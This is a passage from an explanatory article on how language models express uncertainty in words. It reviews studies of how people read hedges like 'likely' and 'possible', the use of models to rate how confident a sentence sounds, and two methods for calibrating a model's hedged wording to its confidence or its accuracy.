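For GPT-4o in English this is 0.663 × 0.113, or about 7.5%. For Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, it is 25%. The multiplication assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often. That is reasonable here, since they never saw the answers, but in ordinary use they would catch some errors because the answer looked odd. The measure also leaves out plain statements, which people trusted most and models write most often.

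These experiments show that doubt in a model's wording changes what people do. Belem and colleagues cite three studies with this general result, including one by Kim and colleagues (2024) on answers that begin "I'm not sure, but…". Both reliance games count "I think" and "perhaps" as weakeners without separating first-person hedges from impersonal ones, so they can't settle whether a model should write "I". Rathi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Xu, Song and Lee in which a medium level of expressed uncertainty increased trust, so more hedging doesn't always mean less trust.

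### Models as readers

Testing wording on people is slow and expensive, so researchers often have a language model estimate how confident a sentence sounds. Belem and colleagues checked how well this works by giving ten models, all from 2024 or earlier, the same task they gave their human participants.

For statements that nobody could check, seven of the ten models matched the group's answers better than the average participant did. GPT-4's average for a phrase was within five points of the human average, compared with nine for an individual person. But the models' answers were bunched around a few numbers. A model can therefore predict how the average reader interprets a phrase without showing how much readers differ.

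The models were worse at judging a speaker's confidence when they had information about whether the statement was true. Belem and colleagues replaced the statements about the boss's pets with trivia, half of it false, and again asked what the speaker believed. A speaker who calls a statement "likely" expresses the same confidence whether it is true or false, and people's answers hardly changed. The six models that had matched people best gave numbers averaging seven points lower for false statements than for true ones, and the gap reached 49.5 points for "possible". Their answers partly reflected their own information about the statement instead of the speaker's confidence in it.

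ChatGPT did something similar when the researchers had it write headlines. One passage reported that scientists thought it "probable" that human activity is the main driver of climate change, and ChatGPT wrote that they "conclude" this. When a passage with the same structure called a link between vaccines and autism "probable", ChatGPT wrote that a study "suggests" a "possible link". A program that measures how confident a text sounds shouldn't interpret "probable" differently depending on the claim, even if many people would approve of both headlines.

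### Training a model to use the scale

If people roughly agree on what hedges mean, a developer can use their readings as a dictionary, estimating the model's confidence in each claim and attaching the matching hedge. Eikema and colleagues did this with three small open models. They made the training examples in five steps:

1. Ask the model a question and take one answer.
2. Split the answer into separate claims. (They skipped this step for short answers, which nearly always contained just one.)
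3. Estimate the model's confidence in the claim from the share of its other answers that don't contradict it.
4. Find the hedge for that level of confidence in a table based on Vogel and colleagues' averages.
5. Put the hedged claims back together as an answer.

They repeated this for ten answers to each of 5,654 questions and trained the model on the results. Suppose that seven of ten answers about the bridge give 1931 and three give 1934. Each 1931 answer agrees with six of the other nine, so its confidence is 6 ÷ 9 = 0.67, which the table labels "likely". Each 1934 answer agrees with two of the other nine, so its confidence is 0.22, or "unlikely". The model trains on seven copies of "It is likely that the bridge opened in 1931" and three of "It is unlikely that the bridge opened in 1934". Because both dates keep their original shares, the model learns to describe its uncertainty without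 changing which answers it gives.

Here is the whole table, along with how often one of the trained models, OLMo 2 13B, used each hedge on new questions about obscure people and works:

| Confidence | Hedge | Share of answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.10 | impossible | 33.9% |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | almost impossible | 20.3% |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | unlikely | 3.0% |
| 0.30 to 0.40 | somewhat doubtful | 15.9% |
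| 0.40 to 0.55 | possible | 7.2% |
| 0.55 to 0.70 | likely | 6.4% |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | quite likely | 3.0% |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | very likely | 7.5% |
| 0.90 to 1 | certain | 1.8% |

The training brought the wording closer to the models' internal confidence. These are scores on the faithfulness measure that Yona and colleagues devised, where 1 is a perfect match:

| | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B |
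| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training, ordinary prompt | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Before training, prompt asking for hedges | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Trained with the hedge as an extra sentence | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Trained with the hedge inside the sentence | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The gains are smaller than they look, because a model that added "probably" to everything would score 0.71, but the better results exceed that. The larger OLMo model did almost as well on two other sets of questions (0.76 and 0.77). With the hedge inside the sentence, however, its share of right answers fell from 23.6% to 21.9% on the obscure questions, and by 3.3 and 0.4 percentage points on the other two sets.

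The table of hedges has a worse problem that doesn't show up in the scores. More than half of the trained model's answers were hedged as impossible or almost impossible. When the model was asked who directed *Two of Us*, one of its answers was "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." This fits the scale as a statement of low confidence, but a reader will take it as a denial and wonder why the model mentioned Michell.

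The error comes from treating words only as points on a probability scale. "Impossible" belongs near zero when people rate how likely an event is, but a model with a weak answer needs a phrase that offers the answer while admitting that little supports it, such as "my best guess, which could easily be wrong, is". Belem and colleagues mention research showing that probability phrases emphasise either that something will happen or that it won't. Numbers can't capture this difference in emphasis, since "there is a small chance" and "it is unlikely" may both mean 15%.

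The evaluation used GPT-5 instead of human readers to judge how certain each answer sounded. GPT-5 was given examples based on the same scale, and its ratings closely matched the researchers' manual ranking of 100 answers. When the researchers tried a different list of hedges, from "highly improbable" to "definite", the score rose slightly to 0.80. Because they had put the new list into GPT-5's instructions, this result shows that a model can learn a different set of hedges, but not that people would understand it equally well.

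### Choosing a hedge by how readers would take it

A developer can have a separate program edit a model's answers instead of retraining the model. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system. Unlike the training method, it aims to match the hedge to the chance that the answer is correct, and it takes account of how much readers disagree about a hedge as well as their average reading.

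Yeh and colleagues started with a list of hedges suggested by a language model, ranging from "I have no idea" to "without a doubt". Another model wrote 20 sentences containing each hedge, and three small models each scored every sentence three times for how confident it sounded, giving up to 180 scores per hedge. Yeh and colleagues summarised each hedge's scores with a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α ÷ (α + β), and the larger α + β is, the more tightly the scores cluster around that mean. Two hedges can both average 0.5 even if one's scores range from 0.4 to 0.6 and the other's from 0.1 to 0.9.

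The system can estimate a model's confidence in several ways, the best of which was to ask the question 20 times. Suppose that 14 answers give 1931. The system sets α to 14 and β to 6, so the mean is 0.7. It then corrects the mean, using questions whose answers are known:

corrected mean = σ(w × ln(mean ÷ (1 − mean)) + b)

where σ(x) is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), and w and b are the values that best fit the model's record of right and wrong answers. If w is 1 and b is −0.85 (invented values for an overconfident model), the corrected mean is σ(0.85 − 0.85) = 0.5. The system keeps α + β at 20, so both parameters become 10. It finds the 30 hedges on its list with the closest means, picks the five whose curves are most similar, and gives them to an editor model, which might write "It's possible that the bridge opened in 1931."

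Eikema and colleagues' table would give "likely" for the same 14 answers out of 20. Both hedges suit their purposes, since "likely" describes how consistently the model answers and "possible" describes how often such answers are correct. Someone deciding whether to use the date needs to know how often such answers are correct, but a developer can provide that only by using graded questions that resemble the user's.

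Yeh and colleagues tested the system on answers from five open models. It reduced the calibration error of the wording by 50% on exam questions, 59% on reading comprehension and 45% on questions designed to attract common misconceptions. When they fitted the correction on one of these sets and applied it to another, the error still fell by 30% to 62%. The system also did better than telling the models to hedge when unsure, and better than giving the editor the target curve without suggesting hedges.

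The attempt to match readers' disagreement is less convincing, because when the estimate comes from repeated answers, the curve's average is meaningful but its width isn't. In that case, α + β always equals the number of times the system asked the question, so asking 100 times instead of 20 would narrow the curve. The system would then look for hedges that readers agree on more, although nothing about the readers had changed.

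The three small models that scored the hedges also judged the final answers. Their ratings agreed fairly well with human ratings on a separate set of sentences (a rank correlation of 0.85), and they were instructed to ignore their knowledge of the facts. But Belem and colleagues found that such knowledge influenced how the models they tested read hedges, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was among the worst affected. One of Yeh and colleagues' judges is a later model of the same size and family. If it rates "possibly" as more confident when the answer is right than when it is wrong, the hedges will seem to fit the answers better than they would to a person. A reliance game like the one with Marvin, using answers from before and after the editing, would show whether people benefit.

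### Is one scale enough?

Both systems reduce a marker to a number between 0 and 1, which leaves out where a claim comes from, whether a figure is rounded and whether the speaker is being tactful.

The reply is that readers have a decision to make, and a single probability is what they need to make it. Suppose that relying on a right answer gains one point, relying on a wrong one loses c points and looking it up scores nothing. If p is the chance that the answer is right, relying on it is worthwhile when

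p > c ÷ (1 + c)

In the game with Marvin, c is 1, so people should rely on any answer that is more likely right than wrong. For a drug dose, where a mistake might be nine times as bad as a right answer is good, they should rely on an answer only if it is at least 90% likely to be right. The answer's tone and the claim's origin are not in the formula, so they can matter only by changing p, the probability that the answer is right.

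This is a good reply for rounding and tact. "About" is part of the claim, so a system can leave it in place and estimate the probability that the bridge is about 270 metres long. A reader who wants to know whether to trust a date loses nothing if the model leaves out a "perhaps" that was only polite. Where polite hedges are kind, as in feedback on an essay, a developer could switch the system off.

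Wording can suggest whether uncertainty comes from the speaker's limited knowledge or from chance in the world, but a probability alone does not. Belem and colleagues cite research in which people took "I am almost certain" to be mainly about the speaker's knowledge, and "I believe it is almost certain" to be mainly about chance. A model might give a 60% chance that a bridge opened in 1931 and a 60% chance of rain tomorrow. A reference book could settle the date but not the weather, so the sensible next step differs even though the number is the same.

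Source attributions are the hardest case because the formula assumes that looking something up always takes the same effort. "According to the city archive" tells readers where to look, which makes checking easier and relying on an unchecked answer less attractive. In one of Eikema and colleagues' examples, before the training, OLMo 2 13B was prompted to hedge and named a director for *Two of Us* "according to IMDb", the film database, adding that it couldn't confirm this. After the training, it offered a different name and called it unlikely. The new answer expresses the model's doubt more directly but no longer tells the reader where to check. The old answer did, though it could mislead because the model hadn't consulted IMDb.

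If a reader takes "possible" to mean one probability for deafness and another for insomnia, a fixed table matching phrases to probabilities will convey different probabilities on different topics. The table also has more steps than readers can reliably tell apart. "Quite likely" and "very likely" are ten points apart, about as far as a typical person's reading of a phrase is from the group's average. Eikema and colleagues suggest fitting the words to each user's own readings, which would help with differences between people but not with the effect of the topic. Printing the number beside the word would address more of the problem. According to Ulmer and colleagues, people tend to prefer giving probabilities in words and receiving them as numbers.
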